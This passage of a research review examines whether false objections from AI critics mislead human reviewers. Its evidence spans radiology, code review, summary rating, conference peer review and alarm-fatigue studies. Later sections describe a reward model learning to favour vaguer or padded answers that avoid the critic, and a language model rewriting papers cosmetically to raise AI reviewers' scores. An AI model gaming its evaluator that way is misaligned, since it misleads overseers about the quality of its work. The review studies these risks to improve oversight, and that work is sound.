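Reviewers may find a real critic's false objections harder to reject than Riley's planted marks. Calling a random word a major error of a random type is often absurd, whereas a critic's mistakes usually have some plausible basis. Crupi and colleagues describe a ChatGPT comment that called an annotation redundant because another method in the program already had it. The other method did not, but a reviewer would have had to check that method to find out. On the other hand, Riley's raters may have trusted the planted marks more because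 they appeared among a careful human rater's work.

The translators also disagreed with real automatic systems. They deleted 25% to 29% of the systems' marks, slightly more than the 21% to 25% they deleted from other people's, and changed about another quarter. They also kept looking for errors, adding between 174 and 202 new marks for every 100 automatic ones, partly because the systems had found far fewer errors than people did. Work that started from automatic marks took slightly less time than work from scratch and was generally better when compared with ratings that people had checked twice.

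### False prompts on medical scans

Radiologists have long used software that marks suspicious areas on scans. Researchers call each mark a prompt, and a false prompt points to disease that is not there. The software gives little or no argument, so a radiologist must decide from the image whether to believe the prompt.

*Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen et al., 2023) describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with what they believed was an AI system. For each mammogram, the system suggested a category on the standard scale from normal to highly suggestive of cancer. The first 10 suggestions were correct, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

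| Radiologists | Right category when the suggestion was right | Right category when it was wrong | Bias toward wrongly high suggestions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% | 4.0 |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% | 2.4 |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% | 1.2 |

The last column is the most relevant to false alarms because it covers cases where the system suggested a more serious category than was correct. Inexperienced radiologists followed these suggestions significantly more than the other groups did. The accuracy figures combine suggestions that were too high with those that were too low.

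These drops in accuracy overstate the harm from wrong advice because the baseline is reading with correct advice, which helped some radiologists avoid mistakes they would have made without it. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a simulation with radiology residents, has a similar problem. It counts every answer that matches the AI's wrong suggestion as automation bias, even if the resident would have made the same mistake unaided. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, also warns against applying Dratsch and colleagues' figures directly to practice, because the AI was simulated and had a high error rate.

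Kim, Schramm and colleagues (2025), in *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms*, did include unaided readings. Nine radiologists checked 20 brain scans for aneurysms (bulges in blood vessels). They read each scan once with a commercial AI system and once without, at least four weeks apart. On ten of the scans, the system had marked at least one harmless feature as an aneurysm. Before the aided readings, the radiologists saw five examples in which the system was right, and they then had to look at its marks first when reading each scan.

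The three least experienced radiologists rated an aneurysm as "certainly absent" in 19 of 30 ratings of the falsely marked spots without the AI, but in only 7 with it. For the three moderately experienced radiologists, the number fell from 18 to 14, which could be chance, and for the three most experienced it stayed at 19. Some of the least experienced radiologists only moved from certain to fairly sure that nothing was wrong. Still, the number of falsely marked spots for which the group recommended a follow-up MRI scan rose from 9 to 21.

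The same novices also gained the most from true prompts. They found 69% of the aneurysms without the AI and all of them with it. Their specificity, the share of healthy cases they correctly cleared, fell from 81% to 66% with the AI, although the drop was not statistically significant with so few readings. Very experienced radiologists found nearly all the aneurysms either way. Withholding the AI from novices to protect them from false prompts would therefore also take it away from the readers it helps most.

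Two of the radiologists told Kim and colleagues that, for legal reasons, they would feel obliged to follow up a prompt even if they doubted it. Reviewers can therefore accept a false objection without believing it. Code reviewers might do the same when a critic warns of a security hole and ignoring the warning would look negligent later.

Experienced readers can resist false prompts well. In *Automation bias in action*, Taib, Partridge and colleagues studied ten readers from the British breast screening programme with a median of 14 years' experience. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reports the results, published in July 2026. On 14 healthy cases for which the AI gave false prompts, the readers' median specificity was 21% when they read alone and 39% when they read with the AI six weeks later, meaning they called back fewer healthy women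 when they saw the false prompts.

The suspicion score shown with each prompt, from 10 to 100, may explain this. On one normal mammogram, the AI displayed two prompts with scores of 35 and one with a score of 10. Six of the ten readers had seen something suspicious on that mammogram when reading alone, but only two did with the AI. The low scores may have reassured them. If so, we can infer little from the result about critics that state every objection with the same confidence. Practice could also have contributed, because all readers did the unaided round first.

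Readers in other studies fell between these extremes. AuntMinnieEurope's *Women's Imaging Insider* reports that radiologists in a Milan experiment followed deliberately wrong AI advice in about a third of cases. In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, a second reader checked a first opinion from either an AI or a person. When the first opinion was wrong, the odds of a correct final decision were about twice as high if that opinion came from the AI. But the AI raised more false alarms than the human first readers, and final accuracy was 80.8% with the AI, compared with 85.0% with a human first reader. Even reviewers who are sceptical of AI can be less accurate overall if it gives them enough false alarms to check.

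Computer-aided detection, an older kind of software, gives an idea of how false alarms affect reviewers in everyday practice. After seven American mammography facilities introduced it between 1998 and 2002, specificity fell from 90.2% to 87.2%, and biopsies rose from 14.7 to 17.6 per 1,000 screening mammograms. The cancer detection rate barely changed, from 4.15 to 4.20 per 1,000. This was not a randomised experiment, and only 156 women had cancer in the period after the change, too few to rule out a modest gain in detection. *Single reading with computer-aided detection for screening mammography*, a randomised trial, was more favourable, concluding that one reader with the software could be an alternative to two readers.

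### When the AI misses a fault

Studies of automation bias often combine false prompts with missing ones, but a false prompt gives the reviewer something to check, while a missing one leaves nothing to notice unless the reviewer searches independently. In the British experiment, missing prompts did far more damage. AuntMinnie reports that on 14 cancer cases the AI had missed, the median share of cancers that readers found fell from 71% without the AI to 39% with it. Eye tracking showed that the readers also looked slightly less closely at these cases.

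An older laboratory study, *Automation*, also suggests that having an automated aid made people less watchful. Participants did the same tasks with or without the aid. Those with it missed more of the events it failed to report than those without it, but did modestly better on events where it worked properly.

Translation raters did not show the same pattern. Zouhar and colleagues hid nonsense phrases in some translations and kept the critic from marking them. Raters with the critic's help marked 71% of these phrases, compared with 56% for raters without it, though nonsense is easier to spot than a faint tumour. Seeing the critic miss the nonsense also made raters more cautious for a while, and the share of its marks they accepted fell from 84% in the document just before the nonsense to 73% in the one just after.

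Looking mainly where the AI points is not harmful in itself. In a 2025 study described in AuntMinnie's *AI helps radiologists focus on lesions more than entire breast on mammo*, radiologists with AI support spent more time on the marked areas and less on the rest of the breast, and detected cancer more accurately. The same habit is harmful when the AI misses more than half of the faults, as ChatGPT did with Tufano's inserted issues. The harm comes from the missed faults, so it would remain even if every objection the AI raised were true.

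### How to find out what code reviewers accept

Tufano and colleagues published ChatGPT's reviews and the developers' final versions, so anyone could check which issues were real. There are only about a hundred issues, and the 24 developers made roughly 210 decisions in total about whether to keep or delete one. Expert programmers who had not seen these decisions could classify each issue as real, trivial or spurious, running the code where necessary. The keep rate for each kind would be far more informative than the overall rate of 89%. Keeping 95% of the real issues and 20% of the spurious ones would mean the developers filtered well, while keeping about 80% of both would mean they did not filter at all, regardless of how many issues were real.

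A new experiment could also find out why reviewers keep false objections. One group would see comments that stay unless deleted, as in Tufano's study, and another would have to accept or reject each one. If the second group kept far fewer false objections, much of the apparent acceptance would come from the default. Reviewers could also give a reason for each decision. *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence* asked radiology residents why they had changed a rating after seeing an AI's output. Some had noticed a finding they had overlooked, while others trusted the AI more than themselves. Those who changed only their confidence did so mainly because they trusted the AI.

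## Do false objections lower ratings unfairly?

When OpenAI tested critiques of summaries, reviewers who saw the critiques gave lower ratings. Much of that drop may have been deserved, because critics also point out real faults. The researchers couldn't tell how much was unfair because they didn't know which summaries were sound. Later studies have the same gap, so nobody yet knows how much false objections lower the ratings of good work.

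### Ratings of summaries with and without critiques

The ratings come from the experiment in which critiques helped labelers find about 50% more flaws. Saunders and colleagues gave each labeler a passage of very roughly 1,500 to 3,000 words, a question about one aspect of it, such as a story's setting, and a short summary that answered the question. Labelers listed every fault they could think of, graded each from minor to critical, and rated the summary from 1 to 7, where 7 meant perfect.

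A model wrote some of the summaries, and a person wrote both honest ones and misleading ones with a flaw that was hard to spot. Labelers judged each kind with and without help, making six conditions. For each question, six labelers who had never seen the passage took one condition each. Those with help saw eight critiques by the model, minus duplicates, ranked by how helpful the model predicted people would find them. Labelers could copy a critique into their own list with one click and then reword it, but they reworded only 15.3% of the critiques they used.

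| | Without critiques | With critiques |
|---|---|---|
| *Model-written summaries* | | |
| Summaries in which labelers found a fault | 54% | 78% |
| Mean rating (1 to 7) | 5.6 | 4.9 |
| *Deliberately misleading summaries* | | |
| Labelers found the planted flaw | 27% | 45% |
| Share of labelers' critiques that were valid | 73% | 71% |
| Valid critiques per summary | 0.62 | 0.96 |

The mean rating of model-written summaries fell by 0.7 points when labelers saw critiques. When Saunders and colleagues collected training data, they required labelers to name a fault whenever they rated a summary below 7. If the same rule applied here, every summary without a named fault got a 7, and summaries with one lost an average of 2.6 points without critiques and 2.7 with them. The critiques may have led labelers to find fault with more summaries without judging each one more harshly. But the averages would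 be the same if, for example, the extra 24% of summaries that they criticised lost only one point each, and labelers took another 0.85 points off summaries they would have criticised anyway.

The largest increase was in minor faults, although labelers also found more major and critical ones. Most of the model's critiques were about something a summary left out. Saunders and colleagues acknowledge that some of the faults labelers found with help were "fairly unimportant or nit-picky".

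### Why the check on misleading summaries is not enough

Saunders and colleagues recognised that labelers who see many critiques might sometimes accept invalid ones. To check, they asked the people who had written the misleading summaries, and so knew what flaws they had planted, to judge the labelers' critiques. The proportion these writers considered valid was about the same whether labelers had help (71%) or not (73%).

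Labelers with help were almost as selective as before, but they listed more critiques overall, including more false ones. The figures in the table imply that invalid critiques per summary rose by roughly 70%, from about 0.23 to about 0.39, while valid ones rose by 55%.

The bigger problem is that every summary in this check had a flaw its writer had tried to make severe, so a low rating was deserved even if the labeler gave it for the wrong reason. The check included no sound summaries, which are the only ones where a false objection can lower a deserved 7. Critiques of sound summaries would probably also be valid less often, because those summaries have no serious fault to find.

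In one sample that Saunders and colleagues published, a model was asked for three ways of accompanying Bach's motets. Its summary correctly listed, in one full sentence, singing a cappella, having instruments double the voices, and using a basso continuo (a continuous bass part). The model then produced three critiques of this summary. The first was that it should explain that "a cappella" means without accompaniment, which is trivial at best. The second was that it should be a complete sentence, which it already was, and the third was that it should use pronouns more clearly, although it contained no pronouns. A human labeler marked all three critiques as unhelpful, but a labeler in a hurry might still have wondered whether a summary with three complaints against it deserved full marks.

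The writers also judged only whether a critique was valid, so a true but trivial objection could pass their check and still lower a summary's rating. The ratings that fell from 5.6 to 4.9 were for model-written summaries, whose flaws nobody had recorded in advance. The writers had checked critiques of a different set of summaries.

OpenAI released the critiques and ratings from the experiment, so other researchers could directly estimate the unfair part of the drop. Experts who had not seen the ratings would first identify the sound summaries among those written by the model or by honest people. The estimate would be how much lower, if at all, labelers with critiques rated these sound summaries than labelers without critiques did.

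### Splitting a drop into fair and unfair parts

Suppose reviewers rate 100 answers, 30 flawed and 70 sound. True objections lead them to lower 20 of the flawed answers by 2 points each, or 40 points in total. False objections that they accept lead them to lower 14 of the sound answers by 1.5 points each, or another 21 points. The mean rating falls by 0.61 points, of which 0.40 is fair and 0.21 is unfair.

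Very different reviewers could produce the same drop. The table compares these reviewers with a more careful group and a more gullible one. The errors are based on the assumption that, without a critic, reviewers rated every flawed answer 2 points too high and every sound one correctly, an average error of 0.60 points.

| Reviewers | Flawed answers lowered | Sound answers lowered | Drop in mean rating | Unfair part | Average error afterwards |
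|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | 28, by 2 points | 5, by 1 point | 0.61 | 0.05 | 0.09 |
| As above | 20, by 2 points | 14, by 1.5 points | 0.61 | 0.21 | 0.41 |
| Gullible | 10, by 2 points | 41, by 1 point | 0.61 | 0.41 | 0.81 |

The critic makes careful reviewers much more accurate, but it makes gullible reviewers less accurate than they are alone. The middle group unfairly lowers its ratings of 14 sound answers, yet its ratings are still more accurate overall than without the critic. In all three groups, the mean rating is within 0.01 points of the correct mean, because flawed answers still rated too high offset sound answers now rated too low. Checking only the mean would therefore not reveal these errors.

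The unfair part also grows as the work improves. Let $b$ be the share of answers that are flawed. True objections lower a share $t$ of the flawed answers by $d_t$ points each, and false ones lower a share $a$ of the sound answers by $d_a$ points each. The drop in the mean is then

$$D = b\,t\,d_t + (1-b)\,a\,d_a$$

In the middle row, where $b = 0.3$, $t = 2/3$ and $a = 0.2$, about a third of the drop is unfair. If only 10% of the answers were flawed and reviewers behaved the same way, the fair part would shrink to 0.13 and the unfair part would grow to 0.27, or two-thirds of the total. A false objection can also unfairly push a flawed answer below the low rating it deserves, but the formula leaves this out.

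Estimating these quantities needs both sound and flawed answers, with random assignment deciding whether a reviewer sees each answer with or without objections. The experiment proposed earlier for separating the three distortions has this design.

### Rechecking answers that a rater called flawless

CriticGPT's developers rechecked ChatGPT answers that a first rater had called flawless. Reviewers with a critique substantially lowered the rating in 24% of cases, compared with 6% for second raters without one. This difference does not necessarily mean that reading the critiques quadrupled the number of answers marked down.

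But the two groups of answers were not comparable. For a large part of the "flawless" data, McAleese and colleagues generated one CriticGPT critique per answer and sent the answer to a reviewer only if the critique named a problem. The 6% figure comes from a separate exercise without critiques, which apparently covered "flawless" answers in general. If CriticGPT is better than chance at finding real problems, the answers it flags are worse than average, and a second rater would mark more of them down even without reading the critique.

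This selection could explain none of the gap or all of it. If CriticGPT flagged a quarter of the answers, including every one that an unaided second rater would have marked down, then 24% of the flagged answers would have received a low rating without anyone seeing a critique. If it flagged answers at random, the whole gap of 18 percentage points would be due to reading the critiques. The effect of selection is probably between these extremes, but McAleese and colleagues do not report what share of answers the critic flagged.

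Researchers could hide the critique from reviewers for a random half of the flagged answers to separate the effect of reading it from the effect of how the answers were selected. Both halves would have gone through the same selection, so any difference in ratings would come from reading the critique. An expert would still have to decide how many of the extra low ratings were deserved.

If a company corrected its training data by rechecking only the "flawless" answers, ratings would fall on average even if every reviewer were accurate. A top rating can only go down, and answers that the first rater marked too harshly would never be rechecked. A fairer procedure would also recheck some low-rated answers, with a model pointing out possible mistakes in the first rater's criticism.

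### Choosing between programs when the right answer is known

McAleese and colleagues also tried critics on a task where reviewers' accuracy was easy to measure. They took difficult competition-style programming problems, which come with tests that a correct program must pass. For each problem, they found one ChatGPT solution that passed and one that failed, and generated a critique of each. Contractors had 20 minutes to pick the correct program and could not run the code.

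Accuracy was slightly higher with the critiques, but the difference could easily have been chance. Contractors did much worse on harder problems, so there was room for a good critic to help. McAleese and colleagues suspect that the critic was outmatched, because they had to generate many programs to get correct solutions to problems this hard, while the critic had only one attempt to find the bug in the failing one. The critic was also an early version the size of GPT-4, without the search procedure they later used to improve critiques, so the result is weak evidence about newer critics.

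The test included a sound program in every pair, which the check on misleading summaries did not. But the test measured choices rather than ratings. A contractor who took two points off both programs because of false objections would still choose correctly, so the results would not show the unfairness.

Saunders and colleagues had earlier tried something similar with summaries, asking labelers which of two was better. They used the combined judgment of five people without help as the correct answer. Critiques written by people made a labeler's choices significantly more accurate, but the improvement from model-written critiques was small enough to be chance. So critiques can help people compare answers if the critiques are good enough. Using the five people's judgment as the standard may undervalue critiques, though, because a labeler who noticed a flaw that all five missed would count as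 wrong.

### Peer review and grading

Scientific peer review also produces numerical scores, and AI conferences have begun testing AI assistance on thousands of papers at a time. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial in which an AI reviewed each of 22,977 papers for the 2026 conference of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI). The AI reviews listed strengths and weaknesses but gave no scores, and human reviewers could see that an AI had written them.

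Among the reviewers and senior committee members who answered a survey, 13.8% agreed that the AI review had changed their evaluation or interpretation of the paper, and 55.6% disagreed. These figures are hard to interpret because people do not always notice what influences them, and any change could have been in either direction and well justified. Respondents considered the AI reviews better than human ones at identifying technical errors, by 0.67 points on a scale from −2 to 2. They also thought the AI reviews were more likely to overemphasise minor issues (by 0.38 points) and to contain technical errors themselves (by 0.22 points). Reviewers therefore saw both useful objections and false alarms.

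Every paper received an AI review, so there was no control group for measuring its effect on scores. Withholding the AI review from a random tenth of the papers would have created one. If average scores varied between papers about as much as at another large conference, where the standard deviation was 0.73 on a six-point scale, this comparison would have had an 80% chance of detecting a difference as small as about 0.05 points. It would not have shown whether the difference was fair.

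Two other conferences did run randomised experiments, and neither found a significant effect on scores. *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (Kim, Deng and colleagues, 2026) compared two groups of papers at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML). Reviewers of the first group could not use AI, while some or all reviewers of each paper in the second group could use it in limited ways. Mean scores were 3.31 and 3.32 respectively. When reviewers under the two policies judged the same paper, their scores differed by an average of 0.002 points (95% confidence interval −0.067 to 0.071).

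This result is precise, but it does not answer the question about critics, because even the more permissive policy allowed reviewers to use AI only to understand papers and polish their writing, and banned asking it for a paper's weaknesses. In a survey, 36.5% of reviewers under the permissive policy admitted at least one banned use, and 22.5% of those under the strict policy admitted using AI. The experiment therefore measured the effect of the policies, and an unknown number of reviewers in both groups may have read AI objections.

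At the 2025 International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), an AI system gave reviewers feedback on their reviews. Thakkar, Yuksekgonul and colleagues (*Can LLM feedback enhance review quality?*, 2025) randomly selected about half of nearly 45,000 reviews to receive this feedback, which mostly asked reviewers to make vague criticisms more specific. The average change in scores did not differ significantly between the groups, and neither did acceptance rates (32.3% of papers with feedback and 30.8% without). But the researchers had designed the system not to suggest new ideas, and one of its components removed nitpicks before reviewers saw them. The result suggests that helping reviewers phrase their own objections does not make them harsher, but it does not show what happens when they are given new objections.

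Outside experiments, AI assistance has been associated with higher scores. *The AI Review Lottery* (Russo, Horta Ribeiro and Davidson, 2025) studied reviews submitted to ICLR. According to a summary in *When Your Reviewer is an LLM* (2025), at least 15.8% of the reviews were AI-assisted, and these gave scores about 0.14 points higher than human reviews of the same papers. The reviewers chose whether to use AI, so those who did may have been more lenient anyway. They may also have asked the AI to draft a whole review, including praise, instead of looking for faults. *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* (2026) found that reviews written entirely by AI gave much higher scores, averaging 7.3 for a GPT model and 6.1 for Claude, compared with 4.3 for human reviewers. An AI model can thus give high scores when it reviews a paper, and may still raise many objections when asked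 only to find faults.

*Peer review should constrain evaluative authority* (2026) reports a test in which four people rated a paper from the same AI critique. They gave it 5, 5, 5 and 6, while its original reviewers had given it 3, 6, 6 and 8. The mean fell from 5.75 to 5.25, but four ratings of one paper are too few to show that the critique lowered it. The narrower spread could also be chance, but it is what one would expect if a shared critique draws people's attention to the same issues. If so, asking several people to rate the work would not average out the effect of a false objection, because they would all have read it.

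*Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations* (Lane and Boussioux, 2025) gives stronger evidence that AI can make reviewers more negative. In its field experiment, 228 people screened 48 business ideas, making 3,002 decisions. Some worked alone, some saw an AI's recommendation, and some saw the recommendation with written reasons. The paper reports that screeners with AI were 19 percentage points more likely to agree with its recommendation, and that the effect was strongest when the AI advised rejection. Written reasons increased their reliance on the AI. However, an explicit recommendation to reject is a stronger signal than a list of faults, and agreeing with it is unfair only if the idea deserved to pass.

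In the university grading experiment described in *AI Assistance for Discretionary Work* (2026), teaching assistants received AI-written feedback drafts only after they had finished grading, so the drafts could not affect those marks. This order is a sensible way to protect marks from false objections, but it also prevents teaching assistants from using true objections to correct their marks.

NeurIPS, another large AI conference, planned a more relevant experiment for 2026. For each paper, the organisers randomly assign volunteer reviewers to work alone, use a language model freely, or use it with structured guidance. They record what reviewers ask and what the model replies, and senior committee members assess the reviews without knowing which method produced them. The records could show whether reviewers lower their scores after the model raises a particular objection. Experts would still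 have to work out which objections were false, because the papers' true faults are not known in advance.

### How unfair ratings could affect a chatbot

In critique-assisted labelling, the reward model learns from any unfair ratings, and the harm depends on which answers attract false objections. Developers usually train reward models on comparisons between two answers to the same request. A common formula for the probability that a rater prefers answer $A$ to answer $B$ is

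$$P(A \text{ preferred}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-[(q_A - c_A) - (q_B - c_B)]}}$$

Here $q$ is the quality the rater would see without false objections, and $c$ is the amount by which false objections lower it. If $c_A$ and $c_B$ are equal, they cancel out and the rater's preference does not change. Suppose instead that $A$ is better by 0.3, but a false objection lowers its perceived quality by 0.5 and $B$ receives none. Raters would prefer $A$ 57% of the time without the objection but only 45% of the time with it, so they would choose the worse answer more often than not.

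Uneven false objections do less damage if they are spread randomly across answers. Some comparisons will favour the wrong answer, but mistakes in one direction will offset mistakes in the other, and the reward model can still learn which answers are better if it has enough data. Saunders and colleagues similarly distinguish labelers' occasional carelessness, which does not reduce accuracy given unlimited training data, from their systematic mistakes, which are a more serious problem.

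A critic's false objections are unlikely to fall on answers completely at random. Suppose a critic has a 2% chance of objecting falsely to each claim in an answer, independently of the other claims. An answer with 10 claims then has an 18% chance of receiving at least one false objection, and an answer with 30 claims has a 45% chance. If these objections lower ratings, the reward model will learn to give higher scores to shorter or vaguer answers, which offer less to object to. The bias could also favor longer answers. The critic that Saunders and colleagues built objected mainly to omissions, so a chatbot trained on ratings made with that critic's help might learn to add unimportant details to its summaries.

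Such training rewards answers in which people, helped by the critic, find no faults. An answer can earn this reward by being good or by avoiding whatever triggers the critic. *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* demonstrated something similar by having a language model rewrite scientific papers using AI reviews of them. The AI reviewers' scores went up although the changes were cosmetic. Human raters might have been harder to fool than the AI reviewers.

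Researchers have measured some of the steps between a false objection and a worse chatbot, but others rest on argument:

| Step | Basis |
|---|---|
| Critics raise false objections | Measured, for example in code review |
| Reviewers accept some of them | Measured with false error marks in translations |
| Reviewers give sound answers lower ratings as a result | Likely, but the drop in summary ratings may have been mostly fair |
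| Uneven false objections distort comparisons | Follows from the formula if they lower ratings |
| The reward model learns the distortion and the chatbot exploits it | Argued, with paper rewriting as an analogy |

McAleese and colleagues say the ideal test would be to train chatbots on ratings made with and without critiques and compare the results, but that this would be expensive. They instead assumed that catching more bugs leads to better chatbots.

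A company could test part of this assumption more cheaply, before training a chatbot. It could have people rate the same answers with and without a critic, and train a small reward model on each set of ratings. Both reward models would then score pairs of equally good answers, where only one answer in each pair has a feature that often attracts false objections, such as an unusual but correct software library. If only the reward model trained on the ratings made with the critic scored the answers with that library lower, it would have learned the critic's mistake.

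## Do reviewers stop paying attention after many false alarms?

False objections can mislead only reviewers who still read them. In laboratory experiments, people respond to fewer alarms when many are false, but a study of air traffic controllers found no sign of this. Developers leave many AI review comments unanswered, although no study has yet shown that earlier false alarms are the reason.

### How people respond to unreliable alarms

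Psychologists call the loss of response after false alarms the cry-wolf effect. In *Cry Wolf*, Breznitz (1984) studied it by warning people that they would receive an electric shock. In one series of experiments, participants received three warnings over three minutes and could take protective action at any time before the shock was due. Most of those who acted did so straight after the first warning.

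Breznitz also treated fear and protective action as separate responses that a false alarm might affect differently. Similarly, a developer may find an AI critic irritating and still check every comment, so a survey about trust cannot show whether people have stopped checking.

*Human Probability Matching Behaviour In Response To Alarms Of Varying Reliability* (Bliss, Gilson and Deaton, 1995) measured how closely people's response rates follow an alarm's reliability. The researchers gave 138 students a demanding task and interrupted it with alarms, of which 25%, 50% or 75% were true. About 90% of the students roughly matched their response rate to the share of alarms that were true, which is called probability matching. The other 10% responded to all of the alarms or none. *The Cry-Wolf Phenomenon* (Bliss, 1993), a dissertation that appears to describe the same students, also reports that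 the urgency of the alarm and the difficulty of the main task changed response rates only modestly.

Probability matching would make a reviewer miss real faults, and a larger share of them when the critic is less precise. Suppose a critic with a precision of 25% raises 100 objections, and the reviewer checks 25 of them at random. The reviewer will find about 6 of the 25 real faults and miss 19, or about three-quarters. With a precision of 75%, the reviewer checks 75 objections, finds about 56 of the 75 real faults and again misses 19, which is now only about a quarter.

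Reviewers should do better than people responding to a buzzer, because an objection contains more information. A developer can see that one comment is about a security hole and another is about a variable name, and check only the first. The extra information helps more when reviewers can tell at a glance whether an objection is real.

False alarms can also cancel out the benefit of warnings. *Can unreliable auditory hazard warnings help the driver?* describes two experiments in which people looked for hazards in road scenes. In the first, an early warning sound helped people detect hazards about 0.4 seconds faster, even though its timing was wrong in 20% of cases. In the second, the errors included false alarms, and the sound no longer helped, even when it was right 80% of the time. The experiments also differed in how common hazards were, so false alarms may not explain the whole difference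 in results.

### Acting on alarms and trusting silence

An alarm system affects people both when it sounds and when it stays quiet. In *Measures of reliance and compliance in aided visual scanning*, Meyer, Wiczorek and Günzler define compliance as the tendency to act on an alert, and reliance as the tendency to do nothing when there is no alert. A developer who investigates each of a critic's comments shows compliance, and one who approves a change because the critic found nothing shows reliance.

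An ideal reviewer's compliance with alarms would depend only on precision, and their reliance on silence only on how often the system is right when it raises no alarm. As the earlier example of 1,000 answers showed, when the reviewed work improves, precision falls, and so does the share of unflagged answers that are flawed. An ideal reviewer would therefore trust each objection less and the critic's silence more.

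*On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance* (Dixon, Wickens and McCarley, 2006) tested whether people treat the two separately. In the experiment, 32 students used a joystick to keep a cursor on a moving target while watching a gauge for failures. The gauge was deliberately hard to read, and students had to calculate whether its value was outside a safe range that changed every 30 seconds. A failure occurred in half of the 80 trials. One group had no help, and the others had an automated aid that spoke a warning when it detected a failure.

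| Automated aid | True alarms | False alarms | Missed failures | Students' detection score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | – | 3.03 |
| Perfect | 40 | 0 | 0 | 3.20 |
| Many false alarms | 40 | 32 | 0 | 2.04 |
| Many misses | 8 | 0 | 32 | 2.61 |

The detection score (d′) measures how well students told failures from normal readings, and higher is better. Both imperfect aids were right in 48 of the 80 trials, and students knew in advance which kind of mistake their aid would make. The aid with many false alarms never missed a failure, but students who used it scored significantly lower than students with the other imperfect aid, and lower than those with no aid.

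False alarms also seemed to make students rely less on the aid's silence. Students whose aid raised many false alarms could safely have ignored the gauge whenever the aid was quiet. Yet on trials with no alarm or failure, they kept the cursor on target less well than students with the perfect aid, which suggests that they were checking the gauge anyway. A reviewer with a noisy critic might similarly recheck work that the critic didn't object to, which takes time but is useful if the critic misses many faults.

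In an experiment by Dixon and colleagues, students whose aid raised many false alarms still responded to 93% of its true alarms, compared with 96% for students with a perfect aid. They also reported a failure after 35% of the false alarms, so their low detection score came mainly from believing false alarms. Dixon and colleagues conclude that false alarms reduced both compliance and reliance and did more harm than misses, but their experiment is better evidence that people believe false alarms than that they start ignoring alarms.

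The groups were also small, with eight students in each before the researchers excluded one student. The two imperfect aids did not differ significantly in how much they disrupted the joystick task. Because half of the trials contained a failure, more than half of the noisy aid's alarms were true. People might ignore more true alarms if only one alarm in ten were true, as can easily happen when a critic reviews good work.

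### Why air traffic controllers kept responding

Air traffic controllers have software that warns them when two aircraft are on course to come too close. Wickens, Rice and colleagues (2009), in *Conflict Alerts and False Alerts in En-Route Air Traffic Control*, examined radar records for 497 of these alerts at five facilities and classified 47% as false. They found no evidence that controllers at facilities with more false alerts paid less attention. These controllers did not ignore more true alerts or respond more slowly, and aircraft did not come too close more often at their facilities.

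Controllers often changed an aircraft's course before the alert. They watch the traffic continuously, so the alert is a second check, whereas Dixon's students had to look away from another task to check an alarm. Controllers can also compare an alert with the radar picture, and people in laboratory experiments ignore far fewer alarms when they can check them against other information. The stakes are also higher for controllers, who could contribute to a collision by ignoring a true alert, while a student might lose a small bonus.

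A code reviewer who reads a change carefully before opening the critic's comments is much like the controllers. A reviewer who relies on those comments to decide where to look is closer to the students, and is probably more likely to miss faults after losing patience with the critic.

The result does not prove that controllers are immune to false alarms, because it comes from only five facilities, which differ in more than their false alert rates. Busy facilities, for example, might have both more false alerts and more experienced controllers, which could hide a modest cry-wolf effect.

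It is also hard to tell why someone did not respond to an alert. *Human Factors Analysis of Safety Alerts in Air Traffic Control* found that controllers did not respond to most of the alerts it examined, but many of these alerts were very brief. *Nuisance alerts in operational ATC environments* (Friedman-Berg, Allendoerfer and Pai, 2008) estimated that 62% of conflict alerts between airports were nuisances, based partly on how often and when controllers responded. This is a reasonable way to estimate nuisance alerts, but it cannot show whether controllers are ignoring alerts that matter, because some of those ignored alerts would be counted as nuisances.

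*The impacts of systematic false alarms on air traffic controllers’ situation awareness* (2024) describes an extreme case, a West African system that produced 315 conflict alerts in 11 months, 313 of which experts judged false. Two true alerts are far too few to measure whether controllers had become less responsive. If most of the work a company's AI critic reviews is sound, the company has the same problem and would need to add test items with known faults to measure its reviewers' responsiveness.

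### How often developers act on AI comments

In code review, researchers can see what happened after each AI comment. *Go Home Copilot, You're Drunk* (Cynthia, Widyasari and colleagues, 2026) analysed 54,713 comments by three AI critics in 341 public Python projects. Developers marked the discussion as resolved for 72.9% of comments by GitHub's Copilot, 67.2% by Cursor and 54.8% by OpenAI's Codex.

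A developer can mark a discussion as resolved with one click, without changing the code. They may do it after fixing a fault, after deciding there is no fault, or just to tidy the page. Some projects don't merge a change until someone has resolved every discussion, which gives people a reason to click regardless of what they think of the comment.

Leaving a discussion open does not mean the developer rejected the comment either. Only 1,056 of the 15,652 unresolved comments received a reply. Cynthia and colleagues read 470 of these discussions and found that in 114 the developer had accepted the comment after all. In another 112, the developer said the code was that way on purpose. Developers called the comment wrong in 67 cases and dismissed it as having little value in 11. In 12 others, they pointed out that the code already dealt with the problem; in one of these, the check the critic wanted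 was four lines above. The remaining cases included disagreements, postponed fixes and questions for colleagues.

Developers clearly described the comment as a false alarm in about a fifth of these discussions. Nobody knows why the other 14,596 unresolved comments received no reply. Some developers may have stopped reading AI comments. Others may have fixed the problem without replying or seen at once that the comment was wrong.

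A high resolution rate may also reflect comments that are easy to resolve. About 88% of the resolved comments from Cursor and Codex were about faults in what the program does, compared with 18% of Copilot's. Many of Copilot's were about documentation or alternative ways to write the code. Across the three critics, developers acted on about 74% of comments about things like naming, documentation and structure, and 67% of those about functional faults. A critic could therefore improve its resolution rate by raising more trivial objections.

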